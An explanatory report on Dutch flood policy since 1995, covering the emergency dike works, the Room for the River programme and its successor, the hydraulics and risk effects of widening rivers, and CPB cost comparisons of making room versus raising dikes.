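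The government drew that lesson first. On 13 February 1995 it presented a Delta Plan for the large rivers, and parliament quickly passed an emergency law that shortened or skipped the usual procedures. Builders had to raise and strengthen the most urgent dikes in 1995 and 1996, and the rest before 2001. Along the Meuse in Limburg, the government put new dikes first and left most of the riverbed work for later. The popular account leaves out this large and hurried round of dike building.

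### From emergency dikes to Room for the River

The government took a first step towards making room in 1996, when it restricted new building in the floodplains. Buildings there obstruct the water and take up space the river needs when it is high. This policy was already called Room for the River, but it only stopped the rivers from losing more space. Work to restore space began along the Meuse in 1997 with Maaswerken, a programme that combined flood protection with shipping, gravel extraction and nature. According to Schielen, several of its plans already existed before the floods sped them up.

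The high water also raised the estimate of the 1/1,250 flow. Statisticians calculate this flow by extending a curve beyond the floods on record, much as Wemelsfelder did for the sea. Adding high floods pushes up the far end of the curve, even if none breaks the record. The Flood Defences Act of 1996 required a review every five years, and the 2001 review raised the design flow of the Rhine from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second and that of the Meuse from 3,650 to 3,800.

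On paper, the Rhine dikes became too low just as the emergency programme was ending. Schielen says that if Rijkswaterstaat had strictly followed its own method after 1995, it would have had to raise all the dikes again. The extra height would have been modest. In 1993 the researchers had calculated that cutting the design flow by 1,500 cubic metres a second would lower the design water level by 20 centimetres on the Nederrijn and 45 on the Waal. In proportion, adding 1,000 would raise it by roughly 15 to 30 centimetres. But the builders would have had to go back to the same villages, as they had at Brakel, and nobody could promise it would be the last time.

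Schielen's second objection is that higher dikes make a failure worse. The higher the water stands against a dike, the more of it can pour through a breach, and the deeper the land behind the dike may flood. Van Dantzig's model left this out because it assumed a fixed loss per flood.

The objection is sound but does not show that raising dikes had stopped making sense. A higher dike still lowers the expected loss as long as the chance of a flood falls faster than the damage rises. At Hook of Holland, each extra 25 centimetres halves the chance of a flood, so the damage would have to double each time to cancel the benefit. Eijgenraam's calculations show that most places could afford to raise their dikes every few decades for a very long time. When Schielen says that you "can't keep doing that indefinitely", he cannot simply mean that the money would have run out.

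In 2000 the government adopted room for the river as its national policy. The budget for the Rhine branches was €1.9 billion. By 2015 the rivers had to be able to carry 16,000 cubic metres a second, with the same standard of 1/1,250, and in the longer run 18,000. The ministry asked the provinces to agree on a package of measures with municipalities and water boards, and to consult residents. Van den Brink and Meijerink (2005), in *Implementing policy innovations*, followed the planning as it happened, and Meijerink had taken part in it as an employee of the province of Overijssel.

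According to *Adaptive multi-level governance through social learning*, by van Herk, Rijke and colleagues, the ministry had learned from two railway projects that ran late and over budget because of regional opposition. Room for the River therefore had the official goal of improving not only safety but also the "spatial quality" of the river area, meaning its landscape, nature and cultural heritage.

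The two goals sometimes conflicted. Water managers put safety first and sometimes preferred dikes, which were relatively cheap. Provincial planners wanted to move dikes back and dig new channels, and early in 2005 they submitted a package that exceeded the budget. They also wanted more time to find extra money for these measures. The cabinet adopted its decision later that year, and parliament approved it in 2006. The programme now had a budget of €2.3 billion, and work began in 2007, twelve years after the evacuation.

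### Why the policy changed

Explanations for the shift to wider rivers include a near miss, an endless cycle of raising dikes, changed environmental values, climate forecasts and plans that were ready in time. They explain different parts of the shift.

The near miss best explains the timing. The Stork Plan was nearly ten years old in 1995, and the protests were twice as old. The evacuation was new, and television showed people on rows of beds in sports halls. Mosselman thinks this created the sense of urgency that finally made a drastic change of policy possible. But the near miss cannot explain why the Dutch chose wider rivers. After the floods of 1926 and 1953 they raised dikes and built dams, and in 1995 they again began with dikes. A fright makes governments willing to spend money on safety, but they could just as well have spent it on raising the dikes again.

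The cycle of raising dikes helps to explain why the Dutch turned to wider rivers. It is the only one of the five explanations that gives engineers their own reason to look for an alternative to height, even without protests or rare species on the floodplain. It also fits the order of events, because the big shift came after the new statistics and not straight after the evacuation. Schielen gave his explanation in 2026, about thirty years later, and people tend to remember policies as more logical than they were. But van den Brink and Meijerink already reported in 2005 that the high water had made river experts aware of the limits of relying only on higher dikes. The explanation is weaker because the cycle was not new in 1995. In 1984 the design levels had gone up by as much as 90 centimetres, several times the likely rise after 1995. An advisory council then considered lowering the riverbed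 and the groynes, the short dams that stick out from the banks, but judged these measures unfeasible, and the dikes were raised again.

Between 1984 and 2000, upsetting people along the rivers came to have more serious consequences. Environmental values explain why the second goal was spatial quality, why provinces and towns got such a large part in the planning, and why another 30 centimetres of dike could seem worse than years of digging in the floodplains. Yet before the high water these values had led only to narrower dikes, and for some time after it they may even have lost influence. *Green shield*, an article in Wageningen University's magazine Resource, says that priorities shifted from nature to safety after 1993 and 1995.

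The Eastern Scheldt and the 1993 decision on the river dikes suggest how the government reconciled the two concerns. In both cases it kept the required level of safety and paid extra for a solution that did less harm. Room for the River did the same on a larger scale. The government had tried lowering the safety standard in 1978, but the protests had continued.

Climate forecasts influenced Dutch river policy later than many accounts suggest. *Transition in governance of River Basin Management in the Netherlands*, by van Herk, Rijke and colleagues, names both the floods and growing attention to climate change as triggers of a "paradigm shift". But the researchers of 1993 deliberately left climate change out, because the climate models of the time divided the world into squares about 1,000 kilometres across, too coarse to predict the flow of a river like the Rhine, and there was no agreement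 on the most likely scenario. The rise from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second came from the review of measured floods.

The forecasts do explain the long-term figure of 18,000 and the rule that everything built by 2015 had to fit with it. That rule favoured measures that would still be useful if the river grew, and it led the government to reserve land for later ones. Some regional authorities did not believe the figure, because they thought the Rhine would flood large parts of Germany before such a flow could reach the Netherlands.

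The Dutch could act on the idea of wider rivers after the evacuation because it already existed, and researchers had calculated what digging away floodplains would do. Mosselman thinks the main lesson is that specialists can prepare a plan in quiet years and carry it out when an event briefly makes people receptive. His account is useful because he was there, and he offers it as a correction to brochures and documentaries that credit the Dutch with long-term foresight. But he probably gives too much weight to preparation. The official study of 1993 had rejected the same idea as an alternative to dikes, so having a plan ready was not enough.

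Mosselman adds a cause that is usually left out, the way Dutch law expressed the flood standard. Until 2017 the law simplified flood safety to a water level that the dike had to withstand, so lowering the river counted as much as raising the dike. The newer standards limit the probability of flooding, including floods from dike failures caused by seepage. Strengthening the dike helps more against seepage than lowering the river a little. Mosselman thinks the Dutch probably would not have embraced wider rivers if the 2017 standards had already existed in 1995.

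### Did accepting a permanent danger cause the change?

Dutch engineers had accepted by about 1940 that floods have no upper limit, and for the next fifty years they responded with higher dikes and dams. This contradicts the popular account, in which the Dutch stopped fighting the water because they realised they could never defeat it. The belief that the danger is permanent was common to the old policy and the new one, so it cannot explain the switch.

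Talk of living with water mostly came after the decisions. A government paper usually known in English as *Living with Water* appeared in 1985, but it was about managing water quality, nature and shipping as one system. Around the turn of the century, after the emergency dikes and the first plans for wider rivers, a public campaign told the Dutch to learn to live with water again. In *Discursive Shifts in Dutch River Management*, Wiering and Arts (2006) asked whether the new language reflected a deep change in institutions or helped the established water managers to adapt.

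A narrower kind of acceptance probably did help cause the change. The design flow of the Rhine had changed three times in less than fifty years, and in 1984 the water levels had risen even though the flow had come down. Anyone who had worked on the river dikes through those decades knew that the next calculation could make a finished dike too low. Van Dantzig had expected each round of raising to last about 75 years, but the first round at Brakel had lasted about ten.

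## How does giving a river more room reduce flood risk?

When a new calculation showed that the dike at Brakel was too low, the usual response was to raise it again. Lowering the water gives the same margin between the river and the top of the dike, and Room for the River lowered the water along the branches of the Rhine.

### Why a wider river runs lower

A river's flow is its width times its average depth times its speed, so in a wider channel the same flow needs less depth. The depth falls by less than the width grows, because friction with the bed slows shallow water more than deep water. In a broad channel with a steady slope, the speed rises roughly with the square root of the depth, which gives:

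Q = c W d^1.5

Here Q is the flow, W the width, d the depth, and c a number that is higher for steeper or smoother channels.

A hypothetical river 500 metres wide and 8 metres deep, moving at 2 metres a second, carries 500 × 8 × 2 = 8,000 cubic metres of water a second. The table compares it with two wider rivers, at that flow and at a flow 10% larger.

| Width | Depth at 8,000 m³/s | Depth at 8,800 m³/s | Rise |
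|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 8.00 m | 8.52 m | 0.52 m |
| 550 m | 7.51 m | 8.00 m | 0.49 m |
| 1,000 m | 5.04 m | 5.37 m | 0.33 m |

Making this river a tenth wider lowers the water by about half a metre. Clearing obstacles lowers it by the same amount if the water then moves a tenth faster at the same depth.

Dutch rivers had become narrower and rougher. *Robust river systems* (Klijn, Asselman and Mosselman, 2018) reports that the Rhine and the Meuse lost more than half of their floodplain in 150 years, as people closed spillways and moved dikes towards the water. In the 1990s researchers located the worst bottlenecks by studying the slope of the water surface. The surface slopes smoothly at ordinary flows but becomes bumpy in a flood, because water piles up behind anything in its way. The researchers found bottlenecks at the cities of Nijmegen, Zutphen, Deventer and Kampen, and smaller ones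 at bridges, ferry quays and industrial sites on raised ground.

Removing a bottleneck mostly helps people upstream of it. Lowering the water there makes the river's slope above it steeper, so the level upstream drops too, by less and less further up. The same flow still arrives downstream. *Flood level peaks at downstream terminations of Room for the River* (2018) even describes a small local rise in computer models where a widened stretch ends.

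### Digging, moving dikes and opening polders

The programme consisted of 39 measures at 34 locations. Many changed only the land between the dikes. Workers dug away the top of the floodplain, where floods had left layers of silt, or cut side channels through it. They also lowered groynes, which are dams that keep the river deep enough for ships by holding the current in the middle. During a flood, groynes lie under water and slow the current. Lowering them reduces this obstruction, and they still guide the current when the river is low. Floodplains silt up again, so some of this digging will need repeating.

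Other measures, which affected far more people, gave the river land that had been behind the dikes. Near Veessen and Kampen, on the IJssel, builders made bypasses, which are extra routes for floodwater between their own dikes. Elsewhere they moved the dike inland or let the river back into a polder.

At Nijmegen the Waal bends sharply and narrows. The plan was to move the dike on the opposite bank, at the village of Lent, 350 metres inland and dig a channel behind the old riverbank, leaving an island in between. This surprised the city, which had just won approval for a large housing development there. Residents who would lose their homes drew up an alternative, but it did not let enough water through to meet the government's conditions. The city then realised that moving the dike was a chance to renew the area, and it made agreements with the state, including one for a new bridge over the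 Waal. The Environment & Society Portal treats the project as a success, and it was one for the city, which got a river park and a renewed waterfront, but the people who lost their homes in Lent got much less of what they had asked for.

The Noordwaard is a large polder on the edge of the Biesbosch, a wetland in the west of the river area. Workers lowered parts of its dike so that high water on the Merwede can flow across the polder towards the sea. This lowers extreme water levels at Gorinchem, a town upstream, by about 30 centimetres. Some households left, while others stayed in houses on raised ground. Farming continues in parts of the polder that the river can now flood.

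In the Overdiepse Polder, beside the lower Meuse in Brabant, farmers had more influence on the design. In very high water, about once every 25 years, the river may now flow over a lowered dike into the polder. Eight farms moved onto terps, large mounds built against a new dike at the back of the polder, and about half of the farmers left. OECD's *The Room for the River programme* credits an interest group with the idea of terps, which let farmers go on living and keeping cattle on land returned to the river.

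The Overdiepse Polder works much like the old Beerse Overlaat, further up the same river. In both places, Brabant farmland floods to keep the water lower elsewhere. But the Overdiepse farmers helped plan the arrangement and received compensation, and their land will flood far less often.

According to *Room for Rivers* (Klijn, Asselman and Wagenaar, 2018), the programme added 4,400 hectares to the 28,800 hectares of floodplain that remained along the Rhine branches. If these branches had lost half of their floodplain, as the Rhine and Meuse together had, the programme restored at most about 15% of the lost area. The water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of occurring each year fell by 0.3 metres on average, which is about how much higher the dikes would otherwise have needed to be for the increased design flow.

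Sources disagree about when the work ended, apparently because they count different things. Asselman and Klijn (2016), in *Making room for rivers*, date it to 2006–2015. The official deadline was 2015, but the bypass at Veessen was not ready until 2017. The OECD dates the projects to 2013–2018, and Rijkswaterstaat says the work started in 2007 and the whole programme was completed in 2019. The safest end date for the whole programme is 2019, though most of the river had its extra room earlier.

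### How much a lower river reduces the risk

Supporters of wider rivers had long argued that lower water levels would make breaches rarer and less harmful, but nobody had properly measured either effect. Asselman and Klijn set out to measure both. They added that a river with more floodplain rises less when the flow is larger than expected. Two years later, they published fuller results with Wagenaar in *Room for Rivers*.

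Klijn and colleagues estimated the chance of a breach using a fragility curve for each stretch of dike. The curve gives the probability that the dike fails, from any of the main causes, at each water level. They combined it with the yearly chance of each water level to get the flood probability, then repeated the calculation with every water level half a metre lower.

On most of the 97 stretches, a breach became 5 to 25 times less likely. On the longer stretches, excluding those where the sea largely sets the water level, it became about ten times less likely on average. The effect varied a good deal. On one stretch along the Waal, the annual chance of a breach fell from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 103,000, while on one along the IJssel it fell only from 1 in 200 to 1 in 390.

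The Room for the River programme lowered the water by 0.3 metres on average, not 0.5, and by different amounts in different places, so these results do not describe what it achieved. If each centimetre of lowering reduces the chance of a breach by the same factor, 0.3 metres would cut that chance to about a quarter.

The calculation also assumes that every dike already meets the stricter 2017 standards, including any strengthening planned until 2050. It therefore only partly addresses Mosselman's point that lowering the water level does less to reduce seepage than strengthening the dike. Lower water does reduce the pressure that drives seepage, and the tenfold improvement includes this effect. But many real dikes were much weaker than those in the calculation, and a weak dike can fail at water levels that floods will still reach after the river is widened.

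When a river has more room, its water level rises less as the flow increases. This benefit is harder to express as a probability, and in 2018 the researchers no longer counted it as a reduction in risk itself. They called it robustness, meaning that a wrong estimate of the flow does less harm. They compared water levels at a Rhine flow of about 9,000 cubic metres a second, which has a 1 in 10 chance each year, and at about 16,250, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. From the lower flow to the higher, the water rises by 2 to 2.5 metres on the narrow Waal. On the IJssel, which has broad floodplains and the two new bypasses, it rises by less than 1.5 metres, and in places by less than one.

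This was a real advantage after half a century of changing estimates. But not all measures provide it equally, and Asselman and Klijn link it to those that add floodplain, such as moving a dike or making a bypass. The IJssel is also vulnerable because it carries only a small share of the Rhine's water. If the water divided differently than expected at the fork and sent an extra 100 cubic metres a second down the IJssel, the river's flow would increase by more than 5%. The same amount would increase the Waal's flow by less than 1%.

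Klijn and colleagues compared hundreds of simulated floods to see how much less harm a breach does when the river is lower. In most dike rings, half a metre more water in the river would increase the damage by 10 to 50%. The difference is often modest because a low polder fills completely either way, and only the depth changes.

In a few places the harm grows much faster. The extra water can fill one dike ring and spill over the far dike into the next, which in the worst case makes the damage about thirteen times as large. Deaths can also rise faster than damage. In the Alblasserwaard and Vijfheerenlanden, the dike ring east of Rotterdam from Eijgenraam's example, half a metre more water adds 26% to the damage but almost doubles the estimated number of deaths, from about 3,800 to 7,500. Adding up the worst breach in each dike ring, the researchers found over 50% more damage and over 70% more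 deaths.

In most places, half a metre changes the harm from a breach by less than half, but changes the chance of a breach about tenfold. Schielen's objection that higher dikes make a breach worse therefore concerns the smaller of the two effects. The objection is strongest where one flooded area can spill into another, and for people who think a very large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total damage.

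For a later set of widening measures, Asselman and Klijn also estimated how much money shallower flooding would save, beyond the savings from fewer breaches. The total was €773 million in today's value, including €656 million along the upper Meuse. The measures there would lower the water by up to 2 metres, the safety standards are much lower, and many people live on unprotected land. The estimate for the Waal was only €60 million. Along the branches of the Rhine, wider rivers reduce risk mainly by preventing floods.

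### High water since the works

The Rhine has not yet risen high enough to test the programme severely. The OECD considers the approach proven because the high water of early 2018 caused no problems, but the river was far lower then than in 1995, when the dikes also held. The evidence that the Rhine branches can safely carry 16,000 cubic metres a second still comes from models.

Maaswerken, the programme to widen the Meuse, met its flood-safety targets in 2017. In July 2021 the river rose higher than in 1993 and 1995, according to Rijkswaterstaat, and no main river dike broke. This is encouraging, but none had broken in the 1990s either, so it does not show how much the widening contributed.

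The same flood also dug holes up to 16 metres deep in the riverbed along the Belgian border. Later floods could dig more, which may expose cables and pipes and undermine banks and flood defences.

### Erosion, drought and Room for the River 2.0

A river that can move sideways wears away its banks. Groynes and dikes hold the Dutch rivers in place, so the current wears away the bed instead. On parts of the Waal, the bed has dropped by 1.5 to 2 metres in recent decades, according to a June letter to parliament, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026).

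A lower bed causes problems when the river is low. The water level drops with the bed and lowers the groundwater, which dries out farmland and nature and damages the foundations of buildings. Hard layers that engineers once laid on the bed, such as the one near Nijmegen, now stick up and hinder ships. Because the Waal has deepened most, it also draws more of the Rhine's water in dry periods, so less reaches the IJssel and the IJsselmeer, the lake that is the country's main freshwater reserve.

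Drought made these problems urgent. Six of the eight summers from 2018 to 2025 were dry. In 2018, low water levels cost inland shipping and its customers an estimated €295 million, and farmers lost between €560 million and €1.9 billion. Nobody knows how much of the farm losses came from the sinking riverbed rather than the lack of rain.

The government launched Room for the River 2.0 on 3 April 2025. *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025) lists five concerns for the programme: carrying floodwater, shipping, fresh water, nature, and the development of the region. The first programme also tried to improve the landscape, but its main task was to lower water levels during floods. The new programme must also keep the river high enough during droughts.

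In July 2026, the cabinet chose a design for the Waal that tries to do both. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), the letter announcing the decision, explains how it should work. Several new channels beside the main one will take part of the water when the river is high, so that the current in the middle slows and wears away less of the bed. Builders will also narrow the main channel somewhat to keep the water deep enough for ships in a dry summer. Boats will drop sand and gravel to replace what the river has carried off. Researchers found that adding sand and gravel could stabilise the bed even without new channels, but would not do enough for shipping, nature or the distribution of fresh water.

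Work will begin on the middle stretch of the Waal. The money reserved until 2039 covers about a third of the estimated building cost, and later cabinets will decide on the rest. The ministry chose to build in stages partly because the exact effects are uncertain and engineers can adjust the design as they learn.

The programme also has to keep land free for floods that may come much later. On 4 December 2026 the minister, Vincent Karremans, named eight more places behind the dikes along the Meuse, Waal and IJssel where the government will forbid new housing estates and large business parks in a few years. Research shows the river will need more room there in the future, according to the letter announcing the decision, quoted in 1848.nl's *Ruimte voor de Rivier 2.0* (2026). People who live or work in these places can stay, and no digging will start yet. Nieuws.nl's *Bouwverbod langs rivieren*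 (2026) reports that the government is lifting existing restrictions at three other sites because the river no longer needs the land.

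## Was making room cheaper than raising dikes?

Making room was more expensive than raising dikes, according to the figures the government had when it chose. In 2005 the CPB, the Dutch bureau for economic policy analysis, compared the plans for the Rhine branches and the lower Meuse. Strengthening dikes alone would cost €1,372 million. The package that the ministry preferred would cost €2,214 million, or 61% more. Both would meet the same legal standard, which required the rivers to safely carry 16,000 cubic metres a second at Lobith.

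The figures come from Ebregt, Eijgenraam and Stolwijk (2005), in *Kosteneffectiviteit van maatregelen en pakketten*, and include future maintenance. The preferred package combined 26 measures to lower the water with €117 million of dike strengthening for places where those measures fell short. The planners had also drawn up two other mixtures. The cheaper one, at €1,998 million, stayed between the existing dikes as much as possible, and the more ambitious one, at €3,101 million, included more nature. Every package that made room for the river cost more than raising the dikes.

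### A price for each effect

The programme had two goals, safety and a better landscape, but only safety was easy to measure. Ebregt and colleagues doubted that a better landscape could be reliably valued in euros. A survey asking people what they would pay for it would have taken a lot of time, and the results might have convinced few of those involved. The researchers therefore worked out what each effect usually cost to achieve.

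They had a database called the Blokkendoos, or box of building blocks, with designs for 715 possible measures. For 622 of these it contained all the information they needed. They priced four effects:

| Effect | Unit | Usual cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower flood level | Square metre | €8,000 (Nederrijn and Lek) to €26,000 (most of the Waal) |
| New nature | Hectare | €229,000 |
| Better landscape | Kilometre of river | €2.5 million |
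| More attractive for recreation | Kilometre of river | €3.2 million |

Lowering in square metres is the drop in the flood level multiplied by the length of river over which it occurs. A 10-centimetre drop along one kilometre is 100 square metres.

The researchers estimated the prices with a regression, a statistical method for finding the prices that best fit the costs of many measures at once. They left out measures above €450 million because a few very large plans, such as a proposed €6 billion channel, would have distorted the result. They also gave expensive measures less weight, so their prices are on the low side.

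With these prices, they could calculate a standard cost for any measure or package by multiplying each of the four effects by its price and adding the results. Most of the 622 had an estimated cost above this standard, which made them expensive for what they delivered. But every type of measure, from lowering groynes to digging bypasses, included some that were good value and some that were not, so the researchers saw no reason to prefer one type over another.

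The standard cost shows only whether a measure is cheap or expensive compared with other ways of getting the same things. Ebregt and colleagues left it to politicians to decide whether a hectare of new grassland is worth €229,000.

### The Waal, step by step

On the Waal and the stretches just above and below it, the plans had to make up for about 29,400 square metres of excess water level. Most of the Waal itself accounted for 14,360 square metres, which comes to €373 million at €26,000 per square metre. The stretch above it adds €37 million (2,884 square metres at €13,000 each), and the rivers further down add €109 million (12,160 at €9,000). The total is about €520 million; the researchers got €517 million using unrounded prices.

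Although dikes do not lower the water, the researchers credited them with the same number of square metres because a higher dike solves the same problem.

| Waal, million euros | Dikes alone | Preferred package |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cost of the required safety | 517 | 517 |
| Standard cost of all other effects | 0 | 341 |
| Total standard cost | 517 | 858 |
| Estimated cost | 771 | 1,025 |
| Estimated cost above standard | 49% | 19% |

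For an extra €254 million, the preferred package delivered additional effects that would usually cost €341 million, so it was better value than dikes on the Waal despite costing more.

Some of those additional effects were of doubtful use, however. The method counts all lowering, even what the legal standard did not require. The Waal package, with its small share of dikes, came to about 44,800 square metres, 50% more than the target. At the prices above, this surplus accounts for at least €140 million of the €341 million, and possibly all of it. The extra lowering would be valuable if the Rhine's flow kept rising, but much less so otherwise.

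The package also contained very good and very bad buys. Lowering the groynes would cost €73 million, against a standard cost of €190 million. Moving the dike at Lent, opposite Nijmegen, would cost €338 million, against a standard cost of €155 million. The city supported the alternative of digging away floodplains elsewhere on that part of the river, which would cost €150 million.

Ebregt and colleagues thought the digging might be enough for several decades. But if the dike had to move later, some of the digging would have been unnecessary, and the land at Lent would have to stay free in the meantime. They could not tell which choice was better in the long run, and advised the government to seriously consider digging, which was cheaper. The government moved the dike. One benefit of that choice, Nijmegen's renewed waterfront, counted for very little in the calculation because the Blokkendoos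 did not record new opportunities for building.

### Dikes on two rivers, room on the other two

The results differed a good deal from river to river. The percentages show how far each estimate lay above or below its standard cost.

| Branch | Dikes alone (million euros) | Compared with standard | Preferred package (million euros) | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJssel | 339 | −20% | 660 | +9% |
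| Nederrijn and Lek | 190 | −21% | 409 | +31% |
| Waal | 771 | +49% | 1,025 | +19% |
| Meuse | 72 | +10% | 121 | −4% |
| Total | 1,372 | +10% | 2,214 | +17% |

On every branch, raising dikes cost less than making room. It was also better value on the IJssel and on the Nederrijn and Lek, but making room was better value on the Waal and the Meuse.

Ebregt and colleagues therefore put together their own package, with dikes on the first two branches, the ministry's measures on the other two, and the cheaper solution near Nijmegen. It would cost €1,487 million, €727 million less than the preferred package, and meet the same safety standard. The country would give up effects worth €287 million at standard prices. Adding back the ministry's full plan for the IJssel would bring the total to about €1.8 billion, still some €400 million less than the preferred package.

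The Nederrijn and Lek were the weakest part of the ministry's plan. At Doorwerth, digging away the floodplain would cost €46 million, against a standard cost of €5 million. The planners had added it to get the last of the lowering they needed. The researchers suggested sending slightly less water down this branch instead. If the target there were 5 centimetres lower, the Waal and the IJssel would have to take at most 1.4 centimetres more.

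Bos and Zwaneveld, who also work at the CPB, write that the study played a major role in the government's negotiations with the regions. The digging at Doorwerth and the new dike at Lent still went ahead, though they were among the measures with the worst results in the study.

The strongest case for giving land back to the river was the Noordwaard, the most expensive measure in the package at €365 million. It cost 24% more than its standard cost, but that standard included nothing for the polder's 468 hectares of new marsh, because the regression showed no extra cost for creating marsh. If marsh were priced the same as other nature, the Noordwaard would be 9% below standard. The area also had only a few hundred inhabitants and dikes on all sides, so protecting it well was expensive per inhabitant.

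New nature was an expensive by-product of Room for the River. The government usually paid €40,000 to €50,000 a hectare for its national network of nature areas, and nature projects along the rivers cost about the same. In Room for the River, a hectare cost around five times as much. The researchers suspected that the 2015 deadline was partly responsible, because it often forced the government to expropriate owners. Nature projects can also go where land is cheap, while a flood measure has to go where it will reduce the risk of flooding. But the price was not unusual for returning diked land to the water. Nine such plans along the Scheldt estuary averaged €381,000 a hectare.

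Combining safety and nature in one project therefore did not save money in general. At €50,000 per hectare, the €842 million cost difference between dikes and the preferred package would have paid for about 17,000 hectares of nature, nearly four times the floodplain that the programme added. This assumes the government could have found that much land without driving up the price.

The loss of farmland was a minor cost. The preferred package would take 1,969 hectares out of farming, and the researchers estimated the loss at about €50 million, including the effects on dairies and suppliers. This was less than the price of the land, which the cost estimates already included.

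### Why the CPB's first comparison looked better for room

Five years earlier, making room had seemed to cost about the same as raising dikes. The CPB had made a quick comparison of several water projects along the rivers and the coast, and Bos and Zwaneveld give its results for the lower rivers:

| Project | Cost per year (million euros) | Land with new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting the Meuse | 150 | 1,982 hectares |
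| Rerouting the Waal | 140 | 3,253 hectares |
| Dividing the water differently between the branches | 110 | 2,308 hectares |
| Raising dikes | More than 110 | None |

Each project would cut the chance of flooding from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000 a year and reduce expected damage by about €1 billion a year. The differences in cost were small compared with that benefit. The three projects that made room also scored better on landscape than dikes, which scored a minus. In the press release for *Space for water; cost-benefit analysis of six projects and some alternatives* (2000), CPB concluded that using farmland to keep out and store water can be economically justified, which is a weaker claim than saying it is cheaper than dikes.

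The figures of 2000 and 2005 do not really contradict each other, because they concern different questions. The four projects compared above were all on the lower rivers, and the CPB assessed them for a flow of 18,000 cubic metres a second. Making room probably compares better with raising dikes when the flow is larger. Each extra centimetre of dike costs more than the last, while a new river channel is expensive to build but can then carry extra water fairly cheaply.

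The options had also changed. In 2000, the cheapest way to make room was to divide the water differently among the branches, because it could then go where there was space. By 2005 the planners had dropped this idea and each branch had its own fixed target, so they had to lower the water level enough on every branch, even on the Nederrijn, where this was expensive.

In 2000, the CPB also gave only a minimum cost for dikes. The 2005 estimates drew on a separate engineering study of the dikes and on hundreds of designs that all used the same unit costs, so they are a better guide to the options the government had.

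### What could justify the extra cost

The preferred package would have been worth building for its safety alone. In *Veiligheid tegen overstromen*, the first part of the CPB's analysis, Eijgenraam (2005) found that the benefits of avoiding floods roughly matched the investment of €2.2 billion. Of the 22 dike rings he examined, 16 warranted more protection than the law required. But dikes would have provided the required safety for much less, so the avoided floods cannot justify the additional €842 million.

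Most of that sum bought things that the CPB did count. At standard prices, the preferred package provided €652 million more in surplus lowering, nature, landscape and recreation than dikes would have. The remaining €190 million needs another justification. Anyone who thinks a hectare of nature by the river is worth no more than one elsewhere would also need another justification for part of the €652 million.

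Landscape is the best candidate, because the CPB analysis by Ebregt and colleagues counted improvements to it but treated every negative effect as zero. For dike strengthening, the Blokkendoos recorded only the cost. Strengthening a dike therefore got the same landscape score whether it destroyed a row of old farmhouses or ran through empty fields. The protests along the Waal had been about such losses.

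The 1993 review gives a rough idea of the cost of sparing the difficult spots. Narrower dikes that spared half of these spots raised the cost of the dike works by about a third. Adding a third to the 2005 estimate for dikes gives about €1.83 billion, still nearly €400 million below the preferred package. Sparing almost all the difficult spots more than doubled the cost in 1993. At that rate, dikes would have cost about €2.9 billion, and making room would have been cheaper. These sums are crude, because the two studies covered different works and the 2005 estimate may already have included some narrow dikes. Still, whether making room was cheaper seems to depend on how much damage to the landscape people will accept.

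Future flexibility is a weaker argument for making room than it sounds. The CPB counted the ability to cope with a larger flow only indirectly, by giving credit for lowering the water level more than required. Eijgenraam calculated that planning for the wrong climate scenario typically adds only about 1% to the total cost of dikes and flood damage, though it added 6% in his later example of the Alblasserwaard. If the water rises faster than expected, the next round of dike building can come sooner.

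He made an exception for large projects with high starting costs, such as the Noordwaard. Moving a dike or opening a polder is so expensive to do twice that the design should suit conditions many decades ahead. Similarly, the bypass near Kampen would cost €147 million, compared with €125 million for dredging the IJssel, but it would eventually be necessary and was better value. The CPB suggested allowing more time for it, since flood protection in that area was not urgent.

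Eijgenraam's calculation counts only the money spent on another round of dike works. It leaves out the burden on residents, such as the people of Brakel, who went through two rounds in about ten years. Much of the appeal of flexibility was that it avoided going back to the same villages, which is an argument about public consent.

The CPB treated lowering the water by a centimetre as equal to raising the dike by a centimetre. It did not count the milder consequences of a flood when the river runs lower and less water comes through a breach. Counting them would favour making room for the river, but probably not by much along the Rhine, since Asselman and Klijn expected shallower flooding to save little on the Waal.

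The same simplification left out an advantage of strengthening dikes. The CPB's safety calculations ignored seepage and sliding, but strengthening a dike can also protect it against both. Many river dikes had these weaknesses and would need strengthening even after the river had been widened.

The last of these benefits, public consent, is the hardest to price. The CPB left it out of its formula but considered it when putting together its own package. For the Meuse branch, it chose the €121 million plan with the Overdiepse Polder over a €96 million plan to deepen the riverbed, partly because the residents were cooperating and the authorities had already signed an agreement.

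The lower price of dikes would have been little use if protests had blocked them for another twenty years. This argument is reasonable given what had happened since the 1970s, but there is also evidence against it. After the evacuation of 1995, the government built dikes quickly, using shortened procedures and with the support of a frightened public. Making room for the rivers also meant that people in Lent and the Noordwaard lost their homes. Widening the rivers may well have been easier to get through parliament and the provinces than a new round of dikes, but nobody knows whether that advantage was worth an extra €842 million.

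### The final bill

At the end of 2017, Room for the River was expected to cost €2,265 million, just under its budget of €2,301 million. A letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer (2018), reports that the programme met its goals within this budget. In an earlier review, the consultants Andersson Elffers Felix (2013) found the budget sufficient but expected some measures to finish after 2015.

The programme did not build everything in the original plan. Five measures became unnecessary because others lowered the water more than planned, and the ministry moved the water-level reduction expected from the Kampen bypass out of the programme. The budget may also leave out money that regional authorities added for the plans they preferred.

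In *Motie van het lid De Groot*, a motion in the lower house, De Groot (2018) praised the programme for finishing on time and within budget. "On time" is generous, since work continued after the 2015 deadline and the programme formally ended only in March 2019, according to *Evaluatie PKB Ruimte voor de Rivier*, a review of its legal and administrative side. De Groot also cited the official evaluation, which credited the double goal of safety and spatial quality with creating a sense of urgency and public support. This is some evidence for the argument about consent, but the evaluators had no dike programme from the same years for comparison.

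Staying within a budget of €2.3 billion does not show that the money was well spent. The official reviews listed in Rijkswaterstaat's *Eind- en deelevaluaties programma's Ruimte voor de Rivier en Zandmaas/Grensmaas* covered topics such as flood safety, spatial quality, cooperation between authorities and control of the programme. When members of parliament asked about value for money, the minister promised to find out how to measure it, and researchers tested methods on a few projects. Nobody seems to have used the final costs to repeat the CPB's comparison with dikes.

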